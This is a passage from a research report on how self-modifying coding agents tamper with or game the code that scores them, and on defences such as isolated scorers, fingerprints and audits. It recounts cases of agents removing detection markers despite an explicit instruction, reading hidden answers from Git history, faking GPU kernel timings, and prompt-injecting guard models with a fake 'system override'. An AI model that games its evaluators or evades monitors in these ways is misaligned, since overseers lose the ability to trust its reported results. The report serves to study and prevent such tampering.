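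Finally, the record of each score should include the version of the evaluator that produced it. Before every evaluation, the outer loop could compute a hash, or short fingerprint, of the scoring code and test data. If the fingerprint changed during a run, the auditor would know that the earlier and later scores might not be comparable, whether an agent had altered the code or a developer had fixed a bug. Zhang, Hu and colleagues promise to release the DGM's evaluation code, but a copy released at the end can't show that every version of the agent was scored with the same code.

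Ouroboros's benchmark runs come fairly close to this standard. The launcher records the agent's exact version and settings before each run, and keeps skipped, timed-out and failed attempts in append-only logs. But self-modification was off during those runs, so they didn't test whether the records would stay intact if the agent were rewriting the code around them.

### How long would it take to read the changes?

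Take a run the size of the DGM's, with 80 diffs. Two published examples give a rough idea of their length. The diff that let the agent replace a string instead of a whole file spans about 100 lines of the editing tool, including unchanged lines shown for context, plus a new test file of 65 lines. Another attempt at finer-grained editing made the same tool about 160 lines longer. Suppose that the average diff has 200 lines and that a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour. Both figures are assumptions, and the reading speed is the shakier one. The reading would take

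80 × 200 / 300 ≈ 53 hours.

Reviewing the changes would take one person about a week and a half. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost about $5,300, compared with about $22,000 for the SWE-bench run. A reviewer who suspected deliberate concealment might manage only 100 lines an hour, which would raise the total to 160 hours and $16,000. A research group could still afford that if it ran the experiment once, but much less easily if it ran it five times with several variants.

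Hope's changes would be harder to review. At 300 lines an hour, and again assuming 200 lines per diff, its 1,522 attempts would take about 1,015 hours to read. Over 161 days, that is 6.3 hours a day including weekends, or slightly more than one full-time job. People could just barely keep up with a single deployment, but a system that edited itself ten times as often would need a team of reviewers.

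The logs are already too long for a person to read in full. One round of HarnessX on 103 GAIA tasks produces about 10 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading them would take about 500 hours. The Digester cuts the logs to roughly 10,000 tokens, which take half an hour to read, but the reader then depends on a model to choose what to keep.

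Reviewers need the logs as well as the diffs, because an agent can run a command that alters a file outside its repository without changing its own code. People could realistically read every diff and a sample of the logs, while simple programs search the rest for events such as writes to the evaluator's folder or connections to unfamiliar addresses. Developers could also ask a model to read everything, though model auditors miss some tampering too.

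## Can the agent reach the code that scores it?

Reviewing an edit protects a system only if the reviewer notices the problem. Developers can also make some harmful edits impossible by keeping the scoring code where the agent cannot change it. Scoring code needs this protection more than most files because the score determines which versions of the agent are used to produce new ones.

Agent-written code can interfere with a score at two points. While the agent edits itself, it has a shell and can open anything in its sandbox. Later, the benchmark's tests run code that the agent has just written. A scorer may be out of reach at only one of these points.

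### Degrees of evaluator isolation

Developers have six main ways to protect a scorer, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Protection | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction not to touch the scorer | Edits by a model that follows the instruction | Edits by a model that ignores or misreads it |
| A hidden scorer | Copying expected answers, or writing code to fit the exact checks | Blind overwriting; leaks through error messages and scores |
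| A read-only scorer | Edits to the scoring files | Reading the answers; faking the results that the scorer reads |
| A scorer restored before each run | Edits that would otherwise carry over to later runs and descendants | Edits made after the restoration; files that the restoration does not cover |
| A scorer in a separate environment | Edits to the scorer at any time, including while it runs | Poor work that the scorer wrongly accepts |
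| A final held-out test | Presenting a score gamed on the search tasks as a real gain | Gaming during the search; flaws that both tests share |

Instructions are a weak way to control a model because nothing enforces them. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a coding agent's harness. The model ignored an instruction to read certain files, so they pasted the contents into its prompt. They used the tools instead of the prompt to limit where the model could write, and the system reverts any change outside the permitted folders.

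Hiding a scorer and write-protecting it solve different problems. An agent that can read a test can write code that returns the expected answers, even if it can't change the test. If the scorer is hidden but not write-protected, the agent can replace the file with one that always reports success.

Read-only protection also depends on whether the agent can undo it. An agent with administrator rights inside its container can often reverse ordinary file permissions, but usually not a read-only mount that developers set from outside. If the outer loop restores the scorer, it has to do so after the agent's last chance to write to it and before scoring begins. It also has to delete files that the agent added, as well as repair the ones the agent changed.

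A held-out test can expose a false score even if the other protections failed, but it can't do so during the search. If a version with a tampered score displaced legitimate ones early on, the developers would find out only after spending their budget. The held-out test's scorer needs protection too, because the final agent's code also runs during that test.

### Altering a scorer and exploiting an unaltered one

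Yu and colleagues report two runs that show why protecting the scoring files is necessary but not enough. Their system evolves a harness to help the agent write code that works and resists attack. On SecRepoBench, one of their benchmarks, the agent fills in a missing piece of a real C or C++ project. Unit tests check whether the code works, and a known exploit checks whether it is secure.

The system normally saves a copy of the evaluator, the task definitions and the tests before each editing step, and restores them afterwards. Each evaluation runs in an isolated container with no network access and with limits on processors, memory and time. The container does not include the reference solutions or the held-out tasks. The agent can therefore rewrite any part of its own harness, but not the files used to score it.

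In one run, Yu and colleagues removed the container and the file restoration. The agent went straight to the scoring file and edited it, and its reported score was 100% on every measure. Because they removed both protections at once, we can't tell whether either alone would have been enough. They also don't report how many times they repeated the run. Still, it is direct evidence that an agent optimising a score will edit the scorer if it can, even when no one has suggested it.

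The other run kept all the protections but changed two rules. The model that edited the harness received the grader's raw error output, and the system accepted any new version that did not lower the share of tasks with working code. This run also scored 100% for code that was both working and secure on the 30 search tasks, up from 46.7% with the original harness. Yu and colleagues inspected the winning harness's output and found that the code was not secure.

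Nobody had altered the scorer in this second run. Yu and colleagues don't describe the shortcut, but the benchmark allows one. Each task tests security with a known exploit, and code can block that exploit but remain vulnerable to a slightly different one. The raw error output probably made this easier by showing the model what the grader was checking. Yu and colleagues blame the acceptance rule, which relied on scores from the same tasks the model was trying to improve on.

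A developer can tell the two failures apart by rescoring the same work with a clean copy of the scorer. The score will fall if the agent altered the scoring file. It will stay the same if the agent exploited an unaltered scorer, and the developer will then need different tests or a close reading of the work to find the exploit. The hash of the scoring code described earlier has the same limit, since it would have revealed the edited file in the first run but not the exploit in the second.

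A milder version of the problem appeared when Yu and colleagues ran the released DGM code on their benchmark. Several evolved agents hard-coded the types of bug typical of the search tasks. One assumed that every task involved reading past the end of a buffer in the same text-decoding step, and based every repair on that assumption. The DGM raised the share of secure solutions from 56.7% to 76.7% on the search tasks, but the share stayed at 46.7% on held-out tasks with unfamiliar types of crash. Harmony Harness raised it from 56.7% to 93.3% on the search tasks and from 46.7% to 66.7% on the held-out tasks.

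The exact sizes of these gains deserve some caution, because Yu and colleagues designed the competing method and each set has only 30 tasks. But the pattern explains why they base their claims on held-out results, since file permissions cannot stop an agent from learning the peculiarities of the tasks it practises on.

Harmony Harness also has a weaker scorer inside the editable region. The harness includes its own tests, which a new version must pass before the system spends money on a full evaluation. The agent can edit these tests, and the easiest way to get past a failing one is to delete it. Ordinary code therefore checks that every named check in the parent version still exists in the child. This blocks deletion, but an agent could presumably keep a check's name and weaken its content.

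### SWE-bench accepts results from a container the agent has changed

The DGM and SICA both use tasks from SWE-bench Verified, so they inherit any weakness in how that benchmark computes its scores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited it and nine other agent benchmarks in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to look for ways to score well without doing the tasks. It found exploits that earn near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified.

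SWE-bench applies the agent's patch inside a container, runs the tests there, and takes the result from their output. Before running the tests, it restores the test files it tracks but leaves other files the agent created in place. Agent-written code can therefore run alongside the tests and change the results they report without altering SWE-bench's scoring code.

On the scale above, SWE-bench restores part of its scorer but does not separate the scorer's evidence from the agent's code. Moving the program that adds up the results to another machine would not fix this, because the results would still come from a container the agent had influenced. Rescoring the same patch with a clean copy would not help either, because the patch would include the code that fakes the results.

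The flaw is hard to repair. After one round of fixes, BenchJack's original exploit mostly stopped working, but when Wang and colleagues ran the tool again, it found new ways to exploit SWE-bench Verified. They conclude that such weaknesses are design choices that small patches cannot undo. In four benchmarks with better separation, up to three rounds of repairs reduced the share of tasks BenchJack could exploit to less than 10%, and to zero in two of them.

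Many software tests make it difficult to separate the agent's code from the code that scores it. A typical Python test loads the patched code into its own process and calls its functions directly, so the test and the code share memory. A safer test would run the patched program in one container, and send it inputs and check its outputs from another. This works well for a web server, but much less well for a library whose functions return complicated objects.

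There is no sign that DGM or SICA agents used this weakness. A general exploit would pass nearly every task, and the best DGM and SICA agents scored 50% and 53%. An agent could have faked results on just a few tasks, but that is unlikely to explain most of the DGM's improvement, because it also made gains on Polyglot and with a different model.

### What could the DGM's "evaluation harnesses" mean?

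The phrase "evaluation harnesses", which the DGM's ethics statement uses in describing the scope of self-improvement, has at least three possible meanings.

The phrase may refer loosely to the agent's own harness, the program that the benchmark evaluates. If so, the agent had no permission to edit the scorer.

The agent's repository may also have contained evaluation scripts that the agent could edit, while the outer loop ran a separate copy. Editing those scripts would change how the agent tested itself but not its official score.

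On the most literal reading, the outer loop scored each child with code that the child could change. If so, a child could have raised its own score as easily as the agent did in the unprotected Harmony Harness run.

The loose reading and the separate-copy reading both fit the evidence better. In the Hyperagents appendix, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues outline the DGM algorithm with the agent doing the modification and the outer loop running evaluation as a separate step. The DGM's scores also rose gradually and stopped far below 100%, but this is weaker evidence, because the models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and might not have exploited access to the scoring code even if they had it.

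In a side experiment, a DGM agent removed markers that a scoring function read from the agent's output. It could do this whether or not it could edit the scoring function, because the code that printed the markers was in the editable region. Zhang, Hu and colleagues could settle whether agents in the main runs could edit the scorer by naming the folder from which the outer loop loaded it and stating whether any agent could write to that folder.

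SICA is in a similar position, but there is more reason for concern because two of its benchmarks are part of the codebase that the agent edits. If the outer loop loads them from the newest version of that codebase, the agent can change its own tests. If it loads them from a clean copy, the agent can still read them.

### Hyperagents: a fixed evaluator and a score that agents can still game

Hyperagents states in an appendix that the evaluator is outside the region the agent can edit, but doesn't explain what enforced that boundary. Third-party documentation describes a writable repository. If the scoring code is in that repository and runs before the outer loop restores the files, an agent could affect its own generation's score, but not those of later generations.

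The meta agent receives the location of earlier evaluation results and can use the results on training tasks as feedback. For paper review and mathematics grading, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues expected agents to overfit the training tasks, so they set aside 100 validation tasks and selected parents by their scores on these tasks. They had no validation set for coding or robotics, so agents in those domains received feedback on the same tasks that determined their chances of becoming parents.

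All four domains had test tasks that neither part of the agent could access. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that this prevents direct leakage of the test but "does not eliminate gaming of the training proxy". An agent could still learn shortcuts that raise its training score, which would make it more likely to be selected as a parent. Its results on the test tasks would show afterwards that the gain was not real.

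During the search in the robotics test, agents wrote reward functions that trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk forward. For the final test, they had to write one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible, which works best if the robot jumps. A reward function that exploited a quirk in the walking score would have helped little with this task. The evolved agents had a median score of 0.372, compared with 0.060 for the initial agent, so the gain is unlikely to come only from gaming the walking task.

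In a preliminary experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also let the agents edit the rule for selecting parents. They report early signs that the agents can rediscover and adapt known search strategies, and they propose making the evaluation process editable in future work. Editable selection creates a risk even if the evaluator is protected. An agent with a true score of 20% could rewrite the rule to always pick that agent's descendants. Every score in the archive would still be correct, but selection would no longer depend on the scores. To detect this, the outer loop would have to record each parent's chance of selection and compare it with the chance under the original rule.

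### AlphaEvolve: checking the output instead of trusting the program

An AlphaEvolve-style pipeline separates the scorer from the model by limiting what the model can do. The model has no shell and doesn't open files, and its proposals can't change a scoring function that sits outside the marked blocks.

When the evolved program runs, its separation from the scoring code depends on how the user wrote the scoring function. If the function loads the program into its own process, the program could in principle change the function in memory, much as a patch can affect the tests in SWE-bench. A safer function runs the program in a separate sandbox, waits for it to finish and accepts only data from it.

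In the graph example, the program would return only a list of connections, and the scoring function would ignore anything the program reported about its own success. A correct checker will give a bad graph a bad score. The same approach works for the 48-multiplication matrix procedure, because anyone can expand the formulas and check that they give the right product.

Mistakes in the checker remain a problem. If it allows too much rounding error when comparing distances, the search may find an invalid construction that passes. A score based on speed is also harder to protect, since the program has to run on the machine that times it.

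Self-modifying coding agents can't easily copy this design because they need a shell, and their output is usually a patch that has to be run to judge its quality.

### Evo-Bench: separating the model that edits from the model that is tested

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures how well language models improve harnesses, has the most complete separation between agent and scoring code among these systems. One model, the evolver, edits the harness of another, the policy model, which attempts the tasks. The evolver's own harness never changes, so this is not strictly self-modification, but the score must still be protected from the model that tries to raise it.

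The evolver can use a shell and the web, and it can read the 160 validation tasks with their expected answers, scores and full logs. Huang and colleagues allow this because the evolver needs to diagnose failures. But it can write only to the policy model's harness and to a scratch folder.

The policy model works in a different sandbox, with a read-only copy of the harness and a version of the task that omits the answers and scoring information. The scoring code runs on the host, along with the code that combines scores and counts evaluations, and neither model can edit it. When the search ends, the framework freezes one harness and tests it on 448 held-out tasks. The evolver gets no information from this test.

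The arrangement blocks edits to the scorer, but an evolver that has read the validation answers could still write them into the harness. This would raise the validation score without helping on the held-out tasks, so the gap between the two scores is a rough warning sign. For example, the harness evolved by Kimi K2.7 Code scored 45.9 on the validation tasks and 38.7 on the held-out ones. Such a gap isn't evidence of cheating, because it may come partly from differences between the tasks and partly from choosing the version with the best validation score.

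The policy model could also find benchmark answers online. Huang and colleagues couldn't block the web because some tasks required searching it. Instead, they scanned the content that web and shell tools returned to the policy model, and gave a score of zero to any attempt that received protected material. They then used a model-based audit to look for efforts to evade the scanner by rewording or encoding the material. The audit found this behaviour in one of the nine evolver models they tested, MiniMax M3. They set the affected scores to zero and recalculated MiniMax M3's result. The audit may have missed cases because a model performed it, so the true number could be higher than one in nine.

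They also keep the tool calls, returned content, harness versions and records of violations. An outside auditor with access to these could check the decision about MiniMax M3 or look for cases the audit missed. An unsuccessful search for answers does not count as a violation, but it stays in the record.

### One score, from test run to archive

Suppose a system like the DGM tests a new agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks, and the agent really solves 12. Its score passes through seven steps before it affects the search, and agent-written code could alter the score at each step unless something prevents this.

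| Step | How agent-written code could alter the score | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent works on a task and produces a patch | It copies a solution or expected answers that it can reach | Keep tests and solutions out of the container |
| 2. The scorer applies the patch and restores the tests | Files that the restoration misses stay in place | Start from a clean copy and accept only permitted changes |
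| 3. The tests run and report results | The patched code runs alongside the tests and changes what they report | Run the tests in a separate environment |
| 4. The scorer reads the results and marks the task | An agent that can write to the scorer or its input changes the mark | Keep both outside the sandbox |
| 5. The outer loop adds up the marks | An agent causes errors that remove failed tasks from the total | Count every task, or repeat those with errors |
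| 6. The outer loop writes the score to the archive | A later agent with write access changes the stored score | Give agents a read-only copy of the archive |
| 7. The outer loop uses the score to choose parents | An agent that can edit the selection rule makes the score irrelevant | Keep the rule fixed and log each choice |

An accurate record would give the agent a score of 12 / 60 = 20%. The DGM's formula would then give it a weight of about 0.05 in the parent draw if it had no children. If it faked passes on another 30 tasks at step 3, its score would be 42 / 60 = 70% and its weight would be 0.88. Such a sudden jump would probably attract attention.

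Step 5 gives the agent a less obvious way to raise its score, which is to cause tasks to be excluded. Benchmark tasks sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a broken download. Yu and colleagues leave these tasks out of the total, which is reasonable when the agent can't cause the failures. But suppose the agent's code can make the test container run out of time, and this happens on 20 of the tasks it would have failed. The outer loop would then record 12 / 40 = 30% instead of 12 / 60 = 20%. The agent's weight would rise to 0.12, about two and a half times what it would be with all 60 tasks counted, even though the agent hadn't faked a pass or changed the scorer. The ten-point gain would also look like ordinary progress. A developer could catch it by storing the number of tasks counted next to each score and investigating any agent whose total was below 60.

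## What tampering has been found in these systems, and who noticed it?

Researchers have found score manipulation at several of these steps. A DGM agent stopped writing the markers that its scorer looked for, and a newer model retrieved the answers to benchmark exercises from a repository's history. Two search pipelines, Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer and AlphaEvolve, exploited weaknesses in the code that checked their results. None of these cases involved an edit to the scoring file like the one in the unprotected Harmony Harness run.

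### The DGM agent that removed its markers

The DGM case comes from a side experiment on invented tool use. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that when the input to Claude 3.5 Sonnet became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without calling the tool. In one log, it had run no tests but reported that six tests on part of Django, a Python web framework, had all passed in 0.001 seconds, and it gave a reason for the short time.

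According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's web page about the project, such false logs became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its changes as having passed. Sakana AI lists this as an example of the DGM hacking its reward function, but the label doesn't fit very well, because SWE-bench runs its own tests afterwards and a false log doesn't help an agent pass them. A much clearer case arose when the researchers asked the DGM to fix the problem.

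The researchers scored each agent on how well it avoided inventing tool calls. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for a log with no invented calls. If it earned that point, it could earn up to one more for using tools in every call to Claude. Without the second point, an agent could have earned full marks by never using a tool. The final score, from 0 to 2, was the average over three SWE-bench tasks. The researchers considered three tasks enough because an agent that invents tool calls on one task will probably do so on others.

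The detector relied on markers that the agent's harness added to the log whenever a tool actually ran. If a marker appeared in Claude's plain text, Claude had imitated a tool call instead of making one.

The DGM ran for 150 iterations. An agent labelled node 96 scored 1.67, the average an agent would get from scores of 2, 2 and 1 on the three tasks. The agents in its lineage first improved the logging of tool calls, then tried several remedies, such as deleting a tool call from Claude's text when no tool had run. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no objective hacking in it.

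Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. The edit that produced it changed the logging code to replace the marked entries with a structured record of the same tool name, input and result, without the markers. A comment in the new code describes this as using a structured format instead of text markers. Claude presumably had no markers left to imitate, so the detector found none, and the agent got a perfect score without solving the problem. The researchers had explicitly told the agent not to change the markers.

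### Why hiding the detector was not enough

Besides giving that instruction, the researchers hid the detection functions from the agent while it modified itself. They report that objective hacking was more frequent when they left the functions visible. They don't give counts, so the size of the effect is unknown. The direction makes sense, though, because an agent that can read a detector can see which text to avoid.

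But the detector read a log, and the agent could edit the code that wrote it. Hiding the detector kept the agent from studying it but did not protect the log. The instruction may also have weakened the secrecy by revealing to the agent that the markers were important.

The detector also counted a missing marker as success. A log could have no markers in Claude's text because Claude had stopped inventing tool calls or because the harness had stopped writing markers, so any edit that broke the logging could look like a solution.

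A simple test could have separated the two. Before scoring an agent, the outer loop could have made it run a harmless tool and checked that the markers appeared in the log, which would have caught node 114. A stronger design would keep the record outside the agent's control. The model provider's reply holds a real tool call in a separate field from the text, so a proxy outside the sandbox could record which replies contained one.

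Nodes 96 and 114 are more alike than their labels suggest. Deleting an invented tool call from Claude's text also removes what the detector looks for, but it is still a partial fix because the false result no longer misleads the agent at later steps. Telling a fix from a hack here requires checking what the agent does next, which the score didn't measure.

The researchers noticed the hack themselves, before they published the work in 2025. Sakana AI says the DGM's traceable lineage of changes let them catch it quickly. That is good evidence that the archive is useful, although a perfect score after two edits also strongly suggested where to look. Neither account states how long the edit went unnoticed. Sakana AI writes that the DGM removed the markers "in some cases", but the paper documents only node 114, so there may have been other cases.

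### "No evidence of harmful or malicious behavior"

Zhang, Hu and colleagues write in the paper's safety discussion that they found "no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior" in the generated agents. They classify node 114 as a case of objective hacking and compare it to reward hacking in reinforcement learning and to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

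The distinction is reasonable. The edit harmed nothing outside the experiment, and nothing published suggests that the model meant to deceive anyone.

The most important fact for oversight is that an agent disabled a detector against an explicit instruction, which the description "not malicious" omits. This report classes that as evaluator tampering, whatever the motive. The paper's safety discussion mentions the experiment only as an example of how self-improvement might make agents safer, and the hack is described in an appendix. Sakana AI describes the hack more prominently, in the safety section of its web page. But it also states there that reviews of the changes found modifications "focused solely on improving coding capabilities", which is hard to reconcile with node 114 unless the statement refers only to the main runs.

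### Answers left in the repository's history

Roesner and Kohno reported a different kind of failure in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (September 2026). They found it while setting up Hyperagents, during tests of whether an attacker could corrupt self-modifying agents through their benchmarks.

The score is the share of Polyglot exercises for which the agent's code passes hidden tests. Each exercise gives the agent a description and an unfinished function. The hidden tests and a reference solution are supposed to be inaccessible to the agent until scoring.

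The system gave the agent a Git repository reset to a version from before the tests and solution were added. Resetting changes the files a user sees but doesn't necessarily delete later versions from the history. Here the later versions remained, and an agent with a shell could retrieve them with ordinary Git commands. In some preliminary runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered the hidden tests and the reference solution this way.

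The agent's container worked as intended. Nothing left the sandbox, and nobody altered the scorer. The agent could look up the answers while solving an exercise, so it didn't need to change its own code. An auditor who read only the self-modifications could easily have missed this. Roesner and Kohno noticed it because they looked at the traces of the model solving the exercises.

They found the same leak in the DGM's code and patched both systems for their experiments. They reported it to the developers of Hyperagents, who confirmed the problem and the proposed fix. The fix removes the Git history from the agent's container. The DGM code they used dates from August 2025, so the leak had been public for about a year.

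Nobody has established that agents used the leak in the original DGM or Hyperagents runs. Those runs used older models on Polyglot, and Roesner and Kohno note that the older models may not have exploited it. The scores are also evidence against heavy use. An agent that copied the reference solution every time should pass nearly every exercise, but the best DGM agent passed 38% of the 50-task subset. Occasional copying would be much harder to detect from the overall score.

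This matters because Polyglot was also a held-out test for the agent that the DGM evolved on SWE-bench. That agent doubled the starting agent's Polyglot score, which is some of the best evidence that its gains were real. If it also searched Git history more often than the starting agent, part of the difference might not reflect better coding. There is no sign of this, and researchers could check by searching the full logs of those runs for commands that read old versions of the repository.

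The case also shows that even an unchanged sandbox needs new tests when developers switch to a newer model, because the new model can find a gap that the old one never tried. In the same study, edits induced by deliberately poisoned benchmarks also passed the panel of model reviewers in SICA's code.

### Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI, which helped develop the DGM, had already run into a version of this problem in February 2025 with its AI CUDA Engineer. This was a search pipeline, like AlphaEvolve, that used Nvidia's CUDA platform to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs). A kernel had to produce the same results as a standard implementation in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and its score depended on how much faster it ran. Sakana AI announced speedups of 10 to 100 times.

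According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined those kernels and found that some exploited a memory flaw in Sakana AI's evaluation code to skip the correctness check. For example, a kernel could exploit such a flaw by returning a block of memory where the evaluation code has already stored the right answer. The kernel would then look correct, and it would look extremely fast because it does almost no work.

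The exploit defeated the main safeguard, a comparison with PyTorch's results. Outsiders found the problem within a month of Sakana AI publishing its claims. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), an article on the technology site Hackster, was updated on 24 February to report that third-party analysis had failed to verify the speedups. The update also quotes the company's admission that combining evolutionary search with language models can "find ways to trick the verification sandbox".

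The company later studied the problem more systematically. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the pipeline on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark for GPU kernels. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels that passed KernelBench's checks had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

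Many of these exploits worked because the tasks were weak, and they needed no access to the evaluation code. Some tasks had outputs so small that rounding tolerance could hide an error. If every correct answer is around 0.000001 and the checker tolerates errors of 0.00001, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass. Other tasks gave nearly the same output for different random inputs, so a kernel could pass by returning a stored answer. Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark that varies the inputs and starting conditions and measures running time in several ways.

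Kernel benchmarks also provide a count of exploits out of a known number of submissions, which is rare in this field. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another benchmark for GPU kernels, used runtime checks and a language model that reads the code to screen every submission from its developers' agent. These checks rejected 589 kernels, or 14.5% of submissions.

| Exploit | How it raises the score | Kernels | Share of submissions |
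|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Computes with less exact numbers and converts the result back | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced timing function | Makes the timer report a false, shorter time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hidden work | Runs calculations in a queue that the timer doesn't measure | 100 | 2.5% |
| Stored answers | Saves results during the correctness check and replays them during timing | 67 | 1.6% |
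| Other | Less common tricks, such as behaving correctly only once | 29 | 0.7% |

Lower precision is arguably a shortcut in the work itself, and it would be sensible in some applications. The next three exploits corrupt the measurement and together account for 7.4% of submissions. The true rate could be higher if the checks missed some exploits, or lower if they flagged legitimate kernels. This figure describes one agent on one kind of task, where speed is the goal and the timer often runs in the same process as the code it times. The rate may be much lower for agents that fix bugs in Python projects.

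### AlphaEvolve and loosely written verifiers

Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and two colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems for *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited loopholes in the setup instead of finding genuine solutions. They don't count how often it happened.

One source of loopholes was a verifier that checked a condition at only some points. Suppose a problem asks for a function that is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at each of those points, but it equals −1 at x = 0.05. A search that tries thousands of functions has a good chance of finding something similar if breaking the rule improves its results.

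Another example comes from the mathematician Paul Erdős's question of whether there is a convex polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. The score measured how close a polygon came to this. According to Tao's blog post about the project, reproduced on another site as *math discovery at scale*, an early verifier was too tolerant when it compared distances. The search could pass its check by placing points almost on top of each other, which makes their distances from any other vertex nearly equal.

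The mathematicians changed the score to prevent this. They fixed the polygon's overall size and divided each vertex's error by the square of the shortest side, so halving that side quadruples the penalty for the same error. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance from it, but none in which every vertex has four. With the original verifier, AlphaEvolve might have appeared to settle an open problem.

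Two further cases arose when the mathematicians let evolved programs call other language models, which became part of the scoring environment.

In the first, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It earned 1,000 points for a correct answer and could spend 10 to ask a simple question of an "oracle", a cheap model that knew the function. The only safeguard was an instruction to the oracle not to reveal the answer. The evolved programs found phrasings that made the oracle reveal it anyway. When asked whether the function was periodic, for example, the oracle might begin its reply with the formula. The best programs then competed on how quickly they could trick it.

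The mathematicians fixed this by accepting only "yes" or "no" and treating any other reply as "yes". This replaced an instruction with a rule that ordinary code enforced, and it seemed to work better. The oracle still gave many wrong answers, which made the game noisy.

The other case was a logic puzzle about three doors and three guards, some of whom lie. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door, and its score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should win the top prize of $110 every time, but the strategy averaged only $83 because the cheap models playing the guards couldn't follow its convoluted questions.

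Simpler wording raised the average to $94. The model that proposed the programs then suggested prompt injection, writing text that overrides another model's instructions. "We attack the framework of the simulation itself", it wrote. The final program scored a perfect $110 by telling each guard that a system override was in effect and that the guard had to answer truthfully.

This case is unusual because the model described its plan to break the rules of the puzzle in a written proposal, whereas the code comment in node 114 gives an innocent reason for removing the markers. Georgiev and colleagues could follow what happened from the questions and from comments the model left in its code, and they reported it in their November 2025 paper. The stakes were low, since the puzzle was a side experiment they had invented.

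None of these exploits needed access to the scoring function, which AlphaEvolve's model can't edit.

### Who found the known cases

The table also includes two cases described earlier, from HarnessX and Evo-Bench.

| Case | Safeguard in place | Who noticed, and from what |
|---|---|---|
| DGM: removed markers | Hidden detector; instruction not to change the markers | Developers, from the lineage of code changes |
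| Hyperagents and DGM code: answers in Git history | Tests and solutions absent from the current files | Outside researchers, from solution traces with a newer model |
| AI CUDA Engineer: avoided correctness check | Comparison with PyTorch's results | Twitter user, from the kernels |
| AlphaEvolve: nearly coinciding points | Numerical check of distances | Mathematicians running the search |
| AlphaEvolve: tricked oracle | Instruction not to reveal the function | Mathematicians running the search, from the oracle's replies |
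| AlphaEvolve: false override message | Instructions to play a role | Mathematicians running the search, from evolved questions and code comments |
| HarnessX: exploited answer format | Model critic and fixed checks | Developers, from later inspection of logs |
| Evo-Bench: evaded content scanner | Automatic scan for protected material | Developers, from a model-based audit |

In most of these cases, the people running the system found the problem. Outsiders found two of the problems after publication, and both discoveries depended on the developers releasing something that others could examine or run. If Sakana AI had published only its average speedups, readers might have doubted them but would have struggled to find the exploit.

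We can't tell from these cases how common tampering is, because most of the reports don't include how many versions someone checked. One known hack among 150 DGM iterations is a rate of one in 150 only if the researchers examined the other iterations closely enough to find any hacks in them.

The known cases are probably also more dramatic than the typical one, because researchers are more likely to look closely at a perfect score or a hundredfold speedup than at a gain of three points. If a system produced ten tampered versions with perfect scores and ten with small gains, and researchers noticed 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, they would find nine dramatic cases and one subtle one.

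For the same reason, counting cases is a poor way to compare safeguards. AlphaEvolve has three rows in the table partly because its users wrote candidly about their failures. SICA has none, which could mean that its agents never tampered with a score or that nobody has looked hard enough.

To get a better estimate, researchers need to check every run in the same way, whether or not it looks suspicious. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* does this for thousands of runs by three leading models on GPU kernels and algorithms. The researchers evaluated the agents' code on held-out tasks as well as on the measure the agents were trying to improve. This can reveal a false gain of a few points that nobody would otherwise have investigated, as long as the held-out tasks don't share the same flaw.

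## Would an audit of the code changes catch tampering?

Another way to check every run the same way is to have a language model read every code change. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, tested ten auditors on changes with known answers, then ran one on the released records of the DGM, Hyperagents and three other systems. It flagged tampering in most DGM and Hyperagents iterations, far more often than the handful of known cases would suggest. The reliability of this result depends on what counts as tampering and how often the auditor is wrong.

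### What counts as tampering

Wang, Zhang and Shao give each case two labels. The first is the role of the code that the edit breaks. Execution code loads and runs a version of the agent, evaluation code turns its output into scores or judgements, and selection code determines which versions to keep or build on. Recording code stores versions, results and decisions. Propagation code passes versions, memory or other context to later iterations.

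The second label is the obligation that the edit violates. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Obligation | What must hold | An edit that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion about its target | Counts any non-empty answer as solved |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches the result or event it describes | Saves 1.0 in place of the computed accuracy |
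| Procedural integrity | A calculation or decision follows its set procedure | Skips a required validation step |
| Authorization and access boundaries | Actions stay within permitted limits | Reads held-out answers |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected files keep their required contents | Rewrites a guard test |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each item has the right version, run and source attached | Files a parent's score under its child |
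| Required-set completeness | Every required item is present when the system needs it | Drops failed tasks before averaging |

Suppose a long and mostly useful code change includes two lines that replace an agent's accuracy score with 1.0 just before the score is saved. The evaluation code still runs the tests and calculates accuracy correctly, but the change violates representational fidelity because the saved score isn't the one the tests produced.

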